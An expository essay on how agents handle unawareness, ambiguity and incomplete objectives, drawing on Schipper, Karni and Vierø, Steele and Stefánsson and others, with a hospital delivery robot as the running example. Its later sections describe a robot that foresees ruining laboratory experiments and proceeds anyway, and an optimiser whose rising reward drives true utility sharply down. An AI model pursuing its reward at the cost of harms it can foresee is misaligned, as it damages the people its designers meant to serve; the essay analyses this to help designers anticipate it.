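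An analyst can still describe unawareness with zero probabilities by pooling the states from every space, keeping the robot's probabilities on the states it considers, and assigning zero to the rest. Schipper proves that this "impersonal" version predicts the same choices. For the robot, it assigns zero to both E and "not E" and puts all the probability on states that don't mention experiments.

Schipper has three objections to the impersonal version. First, it assigns probability zero both to events the agent has ruled out and to events it has never conceived of. Second, an analyst still needs the lattice to see that the two zeros belong to an event and its negation. Third, the zeros can't be the agent's own beliefs, because someone who says "I give E probability zero because I am unaware of it" is thinking about E. The third objection matters less for a robot, since a designer may only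 want to predict what it will do. The first matters more, because the designer can correct the probability if the robot has wrongly ruled out E, but has to add a new variable if the robot lacks E.

The practical difficulties are more serious. A buyer who reads the compensation clause in contract 3 will probably start thinking about lawsuits. Schipper assumes in his theorems that looking at an option never makes anyone aware of anything new, but concedes that this is unrealistic for contracts with fine print. An observer who doesn't know how each option affects awareness may be unable to design the right experiment. The full set of tests also requires choices at several levels of awareness, and an experimenter can't make a person who has learned about lawsuits forget them for the next round. Schipper therefore suggests reading the model as one party's beliefs about how another would choose.

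Testing software avoids some of this. A designer can save a copy of the robot, offer it one bet, and restore the copy before offering the next. If the robot's variables are fixed, a bet cannot add a new one. But a system that reads its bets in English may pick up the missing concept from a bet's wording, as a person would.

### When missing contingencies look like ambiguity

So far, the unaware agent has not suspected that anything is missing. An agent that does suspect this is much harder to distinguish from one that faces ambiguity.

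Dekel and colleagues illustrate the problem with someone who can buy an umbrella, save her money or invest it in Haiti. The umbrella is worth 5 if it rains and 6 if it doesn't, and saving is worth 0 if it rains and 8 if it doesn't. The investment is worth −100 if there is a revolution and 10 otherwise. She thinks only about whether it will rain, so she can work out what the umbrella and the savings are worth in each case, but not what the investment is worth.

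In Ghirardato (2001), in *Coping with ignorance*, such a person is aware that her picture is too coarse. She treats the investment as having a set of possible results, −100 and 10, whatever the weather. Dekel and colleagues describe the resulting rule: for each kind of weather, she values an option at

α × (worst result) + (1 − α) × (best result),

where α, between 0 and 1, measures her pessimism. She then averages over the weather as usual. If rain is as likely as not, the umbrella is worth 5.5, saving is worth 4, and the investment is worth 10 − 110α. She invests only if α is below about 0.04, so even slight pessimism keeps her money out of Haiti.

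Now she is offered two tickets, one that pays 10 if there is a revolution and one that pays 10 if there isn't. If she is fully pessimistic (α = 1), each ticket alone is worth nothing to her, because it might pay nothing, but the two together are worth 10. Someone who has thought carefully about revolutions, but considers every probability from 0 to 1 possible and follows the maxmin rule, would pay the same prices. In Ghirardato's terms, her choices fit a "belief function", which gives an event only the probability of the coarse states that guarantee it. Neither rain nor dry weather guarantees a revolution or its absence, so each of these two events gets zero, although together they get one.

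Her prices for the separate tickets, 0 and 0, also match those of an unaware agent. But she passes the nullness test for awareness, because if she starts with 10 points for sure, she will pay to avoid losing them in a revolution. An observer who tried only bets in which she starts with nothing would misclassify her as unaware, which is why the definition of a null event covers every possible payoff outside the event.

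In Ghirardato's result, this person's choices look like responses to ambiguity even though she obeys the standard axioms of expected utility, adapted to options with sets of results. The apparent ambiguity comes from how she perceives her options. In the earlier working paper, also called *Coping With Ignorance*, Ghirardato (1995) argues that as her perception becomes finer, provided it stays accurate, she behaves more like the standard agent with a single probability. If so, adding variables to a robot's model should gradually make its choices look less like responses to ambiguity.

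One weakness is that Ghirardato starts from the person's perception of her options, which an observer cannot see. *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity* (Epstein, Marinacci and Seo, 2007) instead derives this perception from choices. The agent first picks a menu of options to keep open, and later picks one option from it. She knows that her list of contingencies leaves out details. An investor, for instance, might assign probabilities to every political and economic factor she can think of and still have no single distribution for her returns, because each factor is compatible with many returns.

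Such an agent can benefit from tossing a coin to make a choice. Suppose the robot has two unfamiliar corridors to choose from and suspects that some detail it can't describe makes one of them worth 10 and the other worth 0. In the worst case, either corridor is worth 0. If the robot tosses a coin after the detail is fixed, its expected payoff is 5 whichever corridor is worth 0. Tossing the coin beforehand doesn't help, since in the worst case the detail then makes the selected corridor worth 0. An agent with a single probability gains nothing from the toss at either time.

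Epstein and colleagues give two formulas for the value of a menu x, depending on when the agent expects to learn the missing details. In both, β is an option on the menu and u is a way she might come to value the options. If she expects to learn the details before making her final choice, the value is

min over π in Π of E<sub>π</sub>[max over β in x of u(β)],

where Π is a set of probability distributions over the possible u. She will choose well once she knows u, but she can't say how likely each u is, so she uses the least favourable distribution. If she expects some details to be missing even then, the value is

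E<sub>μ</sub>[max over β in x of min over u in U of u(β)].

Here she will learn only that u lies in some set U, and μ gives the probability of each such set. She has to judge her options by the worst u in U, so a coin toss at the final choice helps. Both formulas take a minimum over things the agent cannot settle, which is also how economists usually model ambiguity. Epstein and colleagues treat this similarity as a finding and conclude that coarse contingencies are one important source of ambiguity.

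Dekel and colleagues had already suggested in 1998 that there might be no distinction between the two to formalize. Ellsberg had found simple choices that conflicted with the standard theory of risk, but nobody had found similar choices that would reveal unforeseen contingencies.

Kochov (2018), in *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies*, uses choices made over time to separate them. Kochov's agent is aware of its own unawareness, so unforeseen events are not null for it. Kochov and Schipper therefore describe different agents, and an event that is unforeseen under Kochov's definition would fail Schipper's test for unawareness.

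An earlier paper, *A Model of Limited Foresight* (Kochov, 2010), shows why time helps to tell ambiguity from unawareness. It proves that any agent whose choices are "recursive" and "consequentialist" has perfect foresight. A recursive agent works backwards, valuing today's plan by the value of what it would do after each thing it might learn. A consequentialist agent ignores possibilities that did not come about. To plan like this, the robot needs a branch for everything it could learn that would matter. A robot facing ambiguity can have all those branches and be unsure only of their probabilities, but a robot with unforeseen contingencies lacks some of them, so it may learn something its plan didn't provide for.

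Kochov's result distinguishes unforeseen contingencies only from recursive models of ambiguity. Some ambiguity-averse agents with non-recursive preferences also abandon their plans, so one abandoned plan would be weak evidence that a robot had not foreseen a contingency. An observer would need a record of what the robot planned, what it learned and what it then did.

### Can one prior cover every case?

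A third position is that all of this is risk, described with too few states. Dekel and colleagues trace the idea to Peter Fishburn, who in 1970 proposed building states out of payoffs. For the choice between the umbrella, saving and investing, a state is a list of three numbers, one for how well each option turns out. The set of states is then complete by construction. The agent only has to forecast payoffs, not foresee their causes, as in Maskin and Tirole's argument about contracts.

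The approach works poorly for inferring what an agent thinks, because Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank every function from states to results. With three options, each state is a triple of numbers, and most functions from such triples to results don't match any choice that someone could actually offer the agent.

David Kreps tied the idea to choices that people could actually face by looking at how much flexibility a person wants. Someone who would rather keep two options open than commit to either must think that each could turn out better. Kreps derived a set of "subjective states" from such choices. Dekel and colleagues point out that these states are not unique. Suppose there are three possible options and a person prefers menus with more options. This preference fits a set of states in which a different option is valuable in each state and the others are worth zero. It also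 fits a set in which the options are worth 2, 1 and 0, in a different order in each state. An observer couldn't tell which set the person had in mind.

Later models identify the states by letting menus contain lotteries, but they usually assume an independence axiom under which the coin toss has no value. Epstein and colleagues reject that axiom for agents who know that their contingencies are coarse. They also report that Kreps thought choices between menus could not show whether a person foresees her subjective states or only acts as if she did. So if a designer insists on being able to change a reward function later, we can infer that she expects to learn something, but not whether she could already say what it might be.

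Adding states doesn't remove the Ellsberg pattern either, because no value of q fits the choices of the person who prefers the tested coin for both heads and tails. A defender of the single prior can call her choices a mistake and build a robot that doesn't make it. This is a reason to design agents with one prior, but it isn't evidence that existing agents have one.

The three positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different agents. Schipper's test separates unawareness from both risk and ambiguity when the agent suspects nothing. When the agent suspects that something is missing, its one-off choices can look just like choices under ambiguity, and only choices over time offer a way to distinguish the two. If it is also willing to put one probability on the payoffs, it behaves as it would under risk. Svetlova and van Elst note that Schipper's expected-utility model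 does not accommodate Ellsberg's pattern, and they propose combining the model with sets of probabilities. The nullness test does not need this change, because the 2011 version uses only preferences. An ambiguity-averse robot that pays 0.5 for one ticket and 7 for the other clearly counts as aware under that test.

### Testing what a reward-driven agent treats as relevant

None of these economists discuss reward functions, but their tests are easy to apply to an agent that plans with an explicit model. A ticket becomes a temporary change to the agent's reward function. The designer adds 10 points to every state in which a trip would spoil an experiment, lets the robot recalculate its values, and checks whether they change. She then does the same for the states in which a trip would do no harm. If the robot's model doesn't distinguish these states, neither addition applies to any state in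 the model, so the robot's values stay the same.

Tickets test the robot's model but not its original reward. When only the designer is unaware, the robot predicts the damage but has no penalty for it. It pays 1 and 9 for the tickets, like any robot that knows the odds, but it would still value the short route at 10 even if it learned that the next trip would certainly ruin an experiment. To find the missing penalty, the designer has to compare two trips that differ only in whether they ruin an experiment, without tickets.

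| Test | Result | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Price the tickets on and against the feature | One probability explains both prices and all other choices | Risk, or ambiguity that the agent's rule ignores |
| Offer the same prizes on a draw with known odds | Prefers the draw both for and against | Ambiguity, or awareness that the model is coarse |
| Follow the agent's plans over time | It learns things that its plans had no branch for | Unforeseen contingencies, if other reasons for changing plans are ruled out |
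| Price the tickets separately | Nothing for one, full price for the other | The agent has ruled the feature, or its absence, out |
| Price the tickets separately and together | Nothing in any combination | The feature is absent from the model |
| Compare trips that differ only in the feature | Prices the tickets normally, but is indifferent between the trips | The feature is in the model and absent from the reward |

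The same tests are hard to use on the designer, because asking how much she would pay to add a penalty for spoiled experiments makes her aware of the experiments. She may then truthfully say that she wants the penalty, and her answer won't show that she had never thought of it. Her original reward function is better evidence of whether she had thought of it, although she may have left the penalty out because she considered the experiments and thought them unimportant.

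### When the designer cannot rank the outcomes

A reward function can also be incomplete when everyone is aware of every outcome and knows its probability, because the designer may be unable to say which of two outcomes is better. Suppose she knows that using the corridor spoils one experiment in ten and that the long route delays medicine for patients. She has never decided how many delayed deliveries are as bad as one spoiled experiment, and thinking about it doesn't give her an answer.

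Economists call such preferences incomplete. All the tests above assume complete preferences, meaning that the agent prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Schipper calls this "a strong assumption".

In the hospital example, let L be the penalty, in points, for a spoiled experiment, so that the short route is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × L = 9 − 0.1L. With the original penalty of 20, it was worth 7. If the designer finds every value of L from 10 to 50 equally defensible, the short route is worth anything from 4 to 8, while the long route is worth 6. She can rank one route above the other only if it is better for every acceptable L, and neither route is.

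A small bonus distinguishes this indecision from indifference. If the short route earns an extra half point, a designer who was exactly indifferent, with L equal to 30, now prefers it. The undecided designer faces a range from 4.5 to 8.5, which still includes 6, so she remains undecided.

It can also be mistaken for ambiguity, because both produce a range of values. In Truman Bewley's model of ambiguity, the agent's preferences are themselves incomplete: it prefers one action to another only if the first is better under every probability in a set, and otherwise sticks with what it was already doing. The designer can tell the cases apart by trying to compare outcomes that are certain, such as one ruined experiment and twenty late deliveries. She can do this if the only problem is ambiguity, because the comparison involves no probabilities, but not if her preferences over the outcomes themselves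 are incomplete. In that case, more data on how often trips spoil experiments won't help.

The designer's problem also differs from that of a robot trying to learn L from her. The robot can treat L as an unknown fact, assign a probability to each value, and ask questions to narrow it down. If the designer has no settled L, there is no such fact to find. Forcing her to choose makes this worse, because her answer will look like a preference even if she has none. If her answers split evenly, a reward model fitted to them will score the two outcomes as equal. The smallest bonus for either one will then determine which is chosen, although she never agreed that it should. An interface that let her answer "I can't rank these" would at least record that she couldn't rank them.

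## How beliefs and objectives change when awareness grows

Awareness grows when an agent conceives of a new possibility. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for learning, doesn't cover this case. It eliminates the states that new information rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest, keeping their ratios, until they add up to one. A state the agent had never conceived of has no probability to scale up. So when the hospital robot first learns about experiments, it needs another rule for revising its beliefs. It also needs scores for outcomes that its reward function doesn't cover.

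### Keeping the old odds

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed applying Bayes' rule in reverse. New states receive some probability, and the probabilities of the old states shrink proportionally, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same.

Suppose the robot thinks the corridor is either clear, with probability 0.9, or blocked, with probability 0.1. It then learns of a third state, in which laboratory staff have set up an experiment in the corridor itself, and gives this state probability 0.2. The old states share the remaining 0.8 at their old odds of 9 to 1:

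- clear: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- blocked: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- in use for an experiment: 0.20

If the robot then hears that nobody is using the corridor today, ordinary Bayesian updating takes it back to 0.9 and 0.1.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from choices. Under their main axiom, becoming aware of new states should not change which of two options the agent prefers if both give the same outcome in every new state. Before it knew about experiments, the robot was indifferent between a ticket worth 1 point if the corridor is clear and a ticket worth 9 points if it is blocked, because 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. Neither ticket is worth anything in the new state, where the corridor is in use, so the robot should still be indifferent, which requires "clear" to remain nine times as likely as "blocked". Another axiom keeps the agent's ranking of gambles over familiar outcomes fixed, so hearing about experiments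 does not by itself change how much the robot values a delivery.

Awareness can also grow when the robot notices a variable that cuts across the states it already has. Suppose the experiments take place in the laboratory next to the corridor, so that one may be running whether the corridor is clear or blocked. Each old state now splits in two. The two "clear" states must add up to 0.9 and the two "blocked" states to 0.1, but the rule doesn't determine how to divide them. If experiments run 30% of the time, whatever the state of the corridor, the result is:

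| | Experiment running | No experiment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Blocked | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

If experiments tend to bring trolleys that block the corridor, the first column might instead be 0.22 and 0.08. They still add up to 0.30, and the old odds are still 9 to 1.

In Karni and Vierø's model, a state specifies what each available action would lead to, so discovering a new outcome adds states, while discovering a new action splits the existing ones. For example, a robot with two routes and two possible outcomes, "on time" and "late", has four states. If it discovers a third outcome, it has nine, including the original four. If it discovers a third route instead, each original state splits into two, making eight.

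Karni and Vierø also consider discoveries that connect a familiar action to a familiar outcome. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but did not imagine that one could contribute to the other. Karni and Vierø treat such a discovery as correcting a probability that had been zero, and the same proportional rule applies. Many discoveries about the side effects of an AI system's actions would be of this type.

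The rule does not give the 0.2 probability. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't give anyone's initial probabilities either. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, show that the probabilities of the newly discovered events determine all the others if the outcomes of different actions are statistically independent. They consider independence plausible for the risks that fracking contaminates groundwater and that imported liquefied gas causes a fire. It is not plausible for the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, because both depend on how common the virus is. Even with independence, somebody has to estimate the new event's probability. That estimate matters more for the robot than the old odds, because the robot should change routes once the chance of spoiling an experiment passes about 0.13.

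### When the old odds should change

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the rule is not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Somebody then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship, and this change is not irrational.

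Splitting old states can also change their probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who wonders whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, and then realises that films also differ in how difficult their language is. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy language, which she associates with thrillers. A thriller therefore seems more likely to her than before. She already had the information about the owner, but couldn't use it until she thought of language difficulty.

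A defender of the rule can split each case into two steps. The person first becomes aware of the new possibility, which doesn't change the odds between the old ones, and then learns something else that does. Steele and Stefánsson call this ad hoc, because nothing happens between the steps that the person could learn from. They accept the rule when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. This seems right, but the agent must then judge relevance before applying the rule.

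Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, raises a harder problem using two cases with the same structure. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and think the singer is equally likely to be either of them. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. The landlord and Bob should remain equally likely, so the probability that the singer is a tenant rises above one half.

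In the other case, somebody is about to toss a fair coin that you believe has a lion on its tails side. You then realise that some coins of this type show Stonehenge there instead. Heads and tails should stay at one half each, and the probability of "Stonehenge" should come entirely from "lion". In both cases you started with two equally likely possibilities and then discovered a new way for one of them to happen. But the odds that should stay fixed are those between "landlord" and the narrow description, "Bob", in the first case, and those between "heads" and the broad description, "tails", in the second, so a rule that uses only your earlier probabilities cannot give both answers.

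The robot can face the same choice. Suppose its camera had always recorded a corridor in use for an experiment as "clear". Then the whole 0.2 probability of an experiment should come out of "clear", leaving 0.70 for clear and 0.10 for blocked, or odds of 7 to 1. If the robot had never encountered an experiment, 0.72 and 0.08 would be reasonable. The original figures of 0.9 and 0.1 are consistent with both histories.

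Mahtani's solution is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have not consciously considered. These attitudes would explain why a visitor is astonished to find another tenant in a small flat she knows well, but only mildly surprised in what looks like shared accommodation. It is unclear what would correspond to such an attitude in a robot with an explicit list of variables, although its records might show how it had classified the new cases. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to Mahtani by separating two stages. The agent first revises what it is aware of, then extends its beliefs to the result. On this view, the designer should establish how "in use" relates to "clear" and "blocked" before asking what happens to the probabilities. A discovery may also show that some of the old states were impossible, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø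 (2020) generalise the rule to allow for this.

### A test with a hidden urn

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020) tested whether people follow the rule. Their 344 participants watched 20 draws from an urn containing 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190, without knowing the proportions. They estimated the probability of each prize and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to a draw. The experimenters then revealed a second urn and emptied its 15 balls into the first. The new balls were worth 15 tokens each in some sessions and 375 in others. Participants then gave new estimates and prices.

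The new balls made up a fifth of the total, the same share as the robot's third state. The true probabilities of the old prizes therefore fell from 0.40 to 0.32 and from 0.60 to 0.48. Participants lowered their estimates by about the right amount, an average of 8 to 10 percentage points for the 80-token prize and 11 to 14 for the 190-token prize.

Some participants were told that the urn held exactly two prizes, and others were warned that new balls might be added. The new prize had one of two values, which made four groups. The ratio between the two old estimates did not change significantly in three of them. In the fourth, where participants had a warning and the new prize was high, the change was significant but small. Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no change" and "some change", favoured no change in every group, by between 6.6 and 16.4 to 1. But only 68 of 343 participants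 followed the rule exactly and kept their ratio constant. The others moved it up or down, mostly by a little.

The experiment is weak evidence about the disputed cases. Participants could see that the old balls stayed in the urn, so keeping the old odds was correct. The surprise was also mild, since a ball with an unfamiliar number still carried a prize. *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2024), the later version of the study, adds situations in which the old setup may no longer apply. In those situations, participants eventually replaced their old model with a completely different one.

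The participants left little room for surprises, which is more worrying for anyone who designs objectives. Their estimates could add up to less than 100%, but before the second urn appeared, 327 of 344 participants left nothing over for a prize they hadn't seen. The warning made almost no difference. Of the 93 participants who were warned and then saw the 15-token balls, none had left room beforehand and 16 did afterwards.

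People did give unseen outcomes some probability when experimenters asked about them directly. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2023) describes a second experiment in which 174 students drew marbles from virtual urns and, after every draw, estimated the chance of a colour they had not yet seen. This estimate fell as they drew more marbles, but about a third of the students still expected a new colour after 30 draws. Once a new colour had appeared and students could be more specific, they gave that colour and any further colours a higher combined probability than they had given all unseen colours before.

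### False models that nothing contradicts

An agent that does not allow for surprises can still learn from one if it observes something its model cannot explain. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) illustrates this with a story in which a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. Residents start breeding cobras to collect it, many of the snakes escape, and soon there are more cobras than before.

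In the formal version, the snake population can be 0, 1 or 2 units. Each unit lowers the governor's payoff by 2, and paying the bounty lowers it by 1. Without a bounty, there is one unit of snakes and his payoff is −2. The governor's model includes hunting but not breeding, so he expects the bounty to eliminate the snakes and give him a payoff of −1. But breeding raises the population to 2 units, so his payoff is −2 × 2 − 1 = −5.

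The governor gave this result probability zero, so Bayes's rule does not determine what he should believe next. The framework assigns him a fallback belief for every observation, including those he thought impossible. Here the fallback is the true model, and he withdraws the bounty. These fallback beliefs are the analyst's description of how he would react, not beliefs he holds in advance, so the analyst has supplied the idea of breeding snakes. The example therefore shows how an agent might act on a discovery, but not how it would make one.

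A false model can also last forever. In another example, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe that the sun would not rise otherwise. They assign a payoff of 9 to a morning with the ritual and a sunrise, and expect a payoff of 0 if they skip the ritual. So they perform it, and the sun rises as they predicted. *Unintended Consequences* calls this a steady state, meaning that the agent's action is best according to its beliefs and what it then observes doesn't change those beliefs. The tribe could discover its mistake only by skipping the ritual, which it sees no reason to do.

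A robot that wrongly believed the short corridor was always blocked would be in the same position, since it would always take the long route. A robot that uses the corridor can also be in a steady state if it records only whether each delivery arrives. It expects 10 from every trip and gets 10, while the laboratory loses one experiment in ten. The governor discovered his mistake because he was already counting snakes, but the robot isn't counting experiments, so it could make thousands of trips without getting any evidence against its model.

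An agent's behaviour may also never settle. Suppose a robot is sure that one of two corridors is passable 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both are passable 50% of the time. If the robot keeps using the left corridor, it finds it passable about half the time and becomes increasingly confident that the right one is better, so it switches. The same then happens on the right. The robot keeps switching forever because it never considers that both corridors might be passable 50% of the time.

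### Leaving room for the unknown

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, let the agent anticipate surprises by adding a catch-all outcome, "none of the above", to its list of outcomes. In their example, a patient chooses between two medications, each of which may succeed or fail, so there are four states. If either drug might also have an effect nobody has thought of, there are nine states, five of which include the catch-all outcome for at least one drug.

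The catch-all has its own probability and utility. A low utility represents fear of the unknown and a high one represents excitement. Karni and Vierø restrict the bets that can reveal this utility to those that somebody could carry out. Nobody can promise to deliver "an unknown side effect" in a state where both drugs simply work. A bet can deliver it only in a state where such an effect has appeared, because people then know what it is.

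After a discovery, the familiar states keep their odds relative to one another, but the probability of the catch-all may go down, up or stay the same. It may go down, as when finding a new region of the Earth left fewer to find, or up, as when discovering the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody could have asked before. Suppose the robot starts with 0.81 for "clear", 0.09 for "blocked" and 0.10 for the catch-all. It then discovers that the corridor may be in use and gives this a probability of 0.20. If the catch-all stays at 0.10, the 0.20 comes entirely from "clear" and "blocked", which fall to 0.63 and 0.07 and keep their odds of 9 to 1.

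Steele and Stefánsson doubt that "none of the above" is always a coherent thought, because the agent would need some idea of the full set of possibilities to subtract the ones it can name. They concede that an agent may still use such a category, but object to the claim that rationality requires one. The doubt seems less serious for a robot, for which "none of the above" can mean an observation that matches nothing on its list, but a ruined experiment may not produce such an observation.

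*Unintended Consequences* uses a related idea in which the chance of a surprise depends on the action. Write ξ(a) for the agent's estimate of the chance that action a leads to something its model cannot explain, and v\* for the value it places on such a surprise. The value of the action is then

ξ(a) × v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (expected payoff of a + discounted value of later choices),

where the agent works out everything in the second bracket from the possibilities it knows. It also has a rule for revising ξ after each observation. In a steady state for this kind of agent, its estimates of the chance of surprise have to stay constant as well as its other beliefs.

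Consider a single trip by the robot, so that there are no later choices. It has never heard of experiments, but it suspects that the short route may bring a surprise and sets v\* at −20. It expects no surprises on the long route. The short route is then worth

ξ × (−20) + (1 − ξ) × 10 = 10 − 30ξ.

This is the formula for the robot that knew the odds of spoiling an experiment, with ξ in place of p. The robot switches to the long route at the same threshold, when ξ exceeds 2/15, or about 0.13. When choosing a route, the robot now treats the unknown as an ordinary risk, with a probability and a value.

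With repeated trips, v\* must also include the value of everything that happens after the surprise. If each day's points count for 0.9 times as much as the previous day's and ξ stays constant, taking the long route every day is worth 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60. If a surprise costs 20 points once and the robot takes the long route from the next day on, v\* should be −20 + 0.9 × 60 = 34, and the switching point is still 2/15. A designer who kept v\* at −20 would leave out the value of all later deliveries, and the robot would abandon the corridor once ξ reached 1/21, or about 0.05.

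Two robots can value an action equally but differ in how they learn. Suppose one robot knows that the short route carries a 0.1 chance of spoiling an experiment, while another expects an unspecified surprise with the same probability. Both value the route at 7, but only the first robot can look up the laboratory's timetable before it leaves. After an accident, the first robot adjusts a single probability. The second has to add a state to its model, decide how the addition changes its old odds, estimate how often the new state occurs, reconsider how likely further surprises are, and decide how bad the accident was.

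### Where the value of surprise could come from

The formula treats v\* as the agent's best guess, which in people may depend partly on temperament. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, before the second urn appeared, participants who had been warned about new balls asked for about 138 or 135 tokens to sell their draw, depending on the session, compared with about 110 for those without a warning. Becker and colleagues interpret this as hope outweighing fear, but add that selling prices tend to be high for uncertain prospects anyway. It is also odd that nearly all of the warned participants had assigned no probability to new prizes.

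A robot could estimate v\* by averaging the values of its past surprises, but only if it can tell how good or bad they were. If its reward function counts only deliveries, a trip that ruins an experiment scores 10, the same as any other. The average surprise on the short route is then worth 10, and the formula becomes 10ξ + 10(1 − ξ) = 10 whatever the chance of surprise, so the robot cannot learn from this reward to avoid the harm. The estimate has to come from someone who can judge the damage, such as the laboratory's staff, and they can report only the accidents they notice.

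Using one value for all actions is also crude. A surprise may be much worse near a laboratory than near a laundry, and a designer who knows this should use a different v\* for each. As she learns more about where surprises are harmful, she comes closer to identifying the contingency itself.

Even if the robot has no reason to think that surprises are more often bad than good, setting v\* to zero does not make unknown effects cancel out. A 0.2 chance of a surprise worth 0 would lower the short route's value from 10 to 8. To leave an action's value unchanged, a surprise has to be worth exactly what the robot already expected from that action. That is 10 on the short route and 6 on the long one, so no single v\* works for both.

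The assumption is therefore that, on average, a surprise leaves things as good as they would have been under the plan. Ignorance doesn't justify that estimate any more than it justifies an estimate of −30. There is also a reason to reject it in a hospital, where people have arranged the building, the equipment and the experiments to suit their purposes, so an unplanned disturbance is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. It is more reasonable to assume that surprises cancel out where nobody has arranged anything, or where both actions expose the robot to the same kinds of surprise equally often. In the second case the effects don't need to average zero, because they affect both actions equally.

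### Carrying an old reward into a finer model

After the robot adds experiments to its model, its reward function still covers only the old states. The simplest way to extend it is by projection, the operation that connects state spaces in the lattice by erasing facts. The robot gives each new state the reward of the old state that remains when the new fact is erased. A trip through a clear corridor was worth 10, so it is now worth 10 whether or not it ruins an experiment.

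The robot is then aware of experiments but still indifferent to them. This is sensible for most new variables. If the robot learns to distinguish blue floor tiles from green ones, for example, its reward should probably ignore the difference. But if the designer left out the penalty because she hadn't thought of experiments, projection preserves her mistake in the new model. The robot moves from the "both unaware" case to the "designer only" case, in which it predicts the damage and goes ahead anyway.

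Projection is only one of several extensions that fit the old score. Suppose that three trips in ten would ruin an experiment. The designer's 10 could have meant any of the following:

| What the old 10 meant | Trip that ruins an experiment | Trip that does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Every delivery is worth 10 | 10 | 10 |
| An ordinary delivery is worth 10, and she had not considered others | Unknown | 10 |
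| Deliveries are worth 10 on average, with the damage already counted | For example, −20 | About 22.9 |

In the last row, 0.3 × (−20) + 0.7 × 22.9 is approximately 10. A designer who scored the corridor by averaging the results of past trips would have meant something like this. The boat-race and box-carrying examples fit the middle row better, since those designers were thinking of normal races and empty rooms. The score is 10 in every row, so the robot cannot tell from the reward function alone what the designer meant.

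Peter de Blanc discussed a more general form of the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent may define its goal in terms of the things its model contains, and then replace the model with a better one that no longer contains them. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent cannot plan until it works out what its goal means in the new model. In one approach de Blanc explores, the agent looks for a mapping between the two models that preserves the effects of actions as closely as possible, and then uses it to translate its old goal.

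This approach is useful when a new model describes the same things in different terms, but it doesn't help with the robot's missing penalty. Whether an experiment is running doesn't affect how the robot moves, so a mapping that erases that fact still preserves the robot's movements perfectly. The translated reward is then the projected one, which is 10 whether or not an experiment is running. A close match between the models is evidence that the robot has understood how corridors work, but it doesn't show how much anyone cares about the experiments.

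Karni and Vierø's theory assigns utilities to outcomes, so it handles the two kinds of discovery differently. If the robot's new variable only splits old states, the outcomes and their utilities stay the same. If "experiment ruined" enters the model as a new outcome, the old utilities still carry over, but the new outcome has no utility until somebody supplies one. Depending on how the designer has set up the model, the same discovery can therefore leave the robot indifferent to ruining the experiment, with no sign that a utility is missing, or leave a visible gap. The gap seems safer, because a program that cannot compute a score has to stop or ask instead of computing 10 and continuing down the corridor.

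## What is lost when an optimiser's objective has parts missing

If a hospital robot's reward leaves out the laboratory, the robot might ruin one experiment in ten and never do more damage than that. It might instead do more damage as it gets better at its job. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when greater ability leads to more damage.

In their model, the designer cares about L attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. Her reward function can include only J < L of them. The attributes draw on shared resources, so once those are fully in use, raising one attribute means lowering another. The robot starts from a feasible state and changes the world gradually, and in the long run it raises its reward as high as the resources allow.

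Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that ranks content for users. True utility is the sum of four attributes its designers care about: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention and the space on the page are limited, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best arrangement gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system rewarded only for revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell started their system from a ranking with high diversity and well-being, utility rose at first and later fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes they put in the reward.

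### When the loss has no limit

A version with two attributes shows how bad this can get. Let d be the amount of delivery service that the hospital robot provides, and let q be the number of weeks by which the laboratory is ahead of schedule, which is negative if it is behind. The robot and the laboratory share a corridor and some staff, so d + q can be at most 10. The designer's true utility is

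U = d − 2<sup>−q</sup>.

The second term is a penalty of 1 when the laboratory is on schedule. It doubles with each week the laboratory loses and halves with each week it gains. The reward function includes only d.

| Deliveries (d), which is also the reward | Weeks ahead of schedule (q) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 7.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 12 | −2 | 8 |
| 13 | −3 | 5 |
| 14 | −4 | −2 |
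| 20 | −10 | −1,004 |

At first the designer gains, because the laboratory has time to spare. True utility peaks at about 9.09, when the laboratory is half a week behind, and then falls faster and faster while the reward keeps rising.

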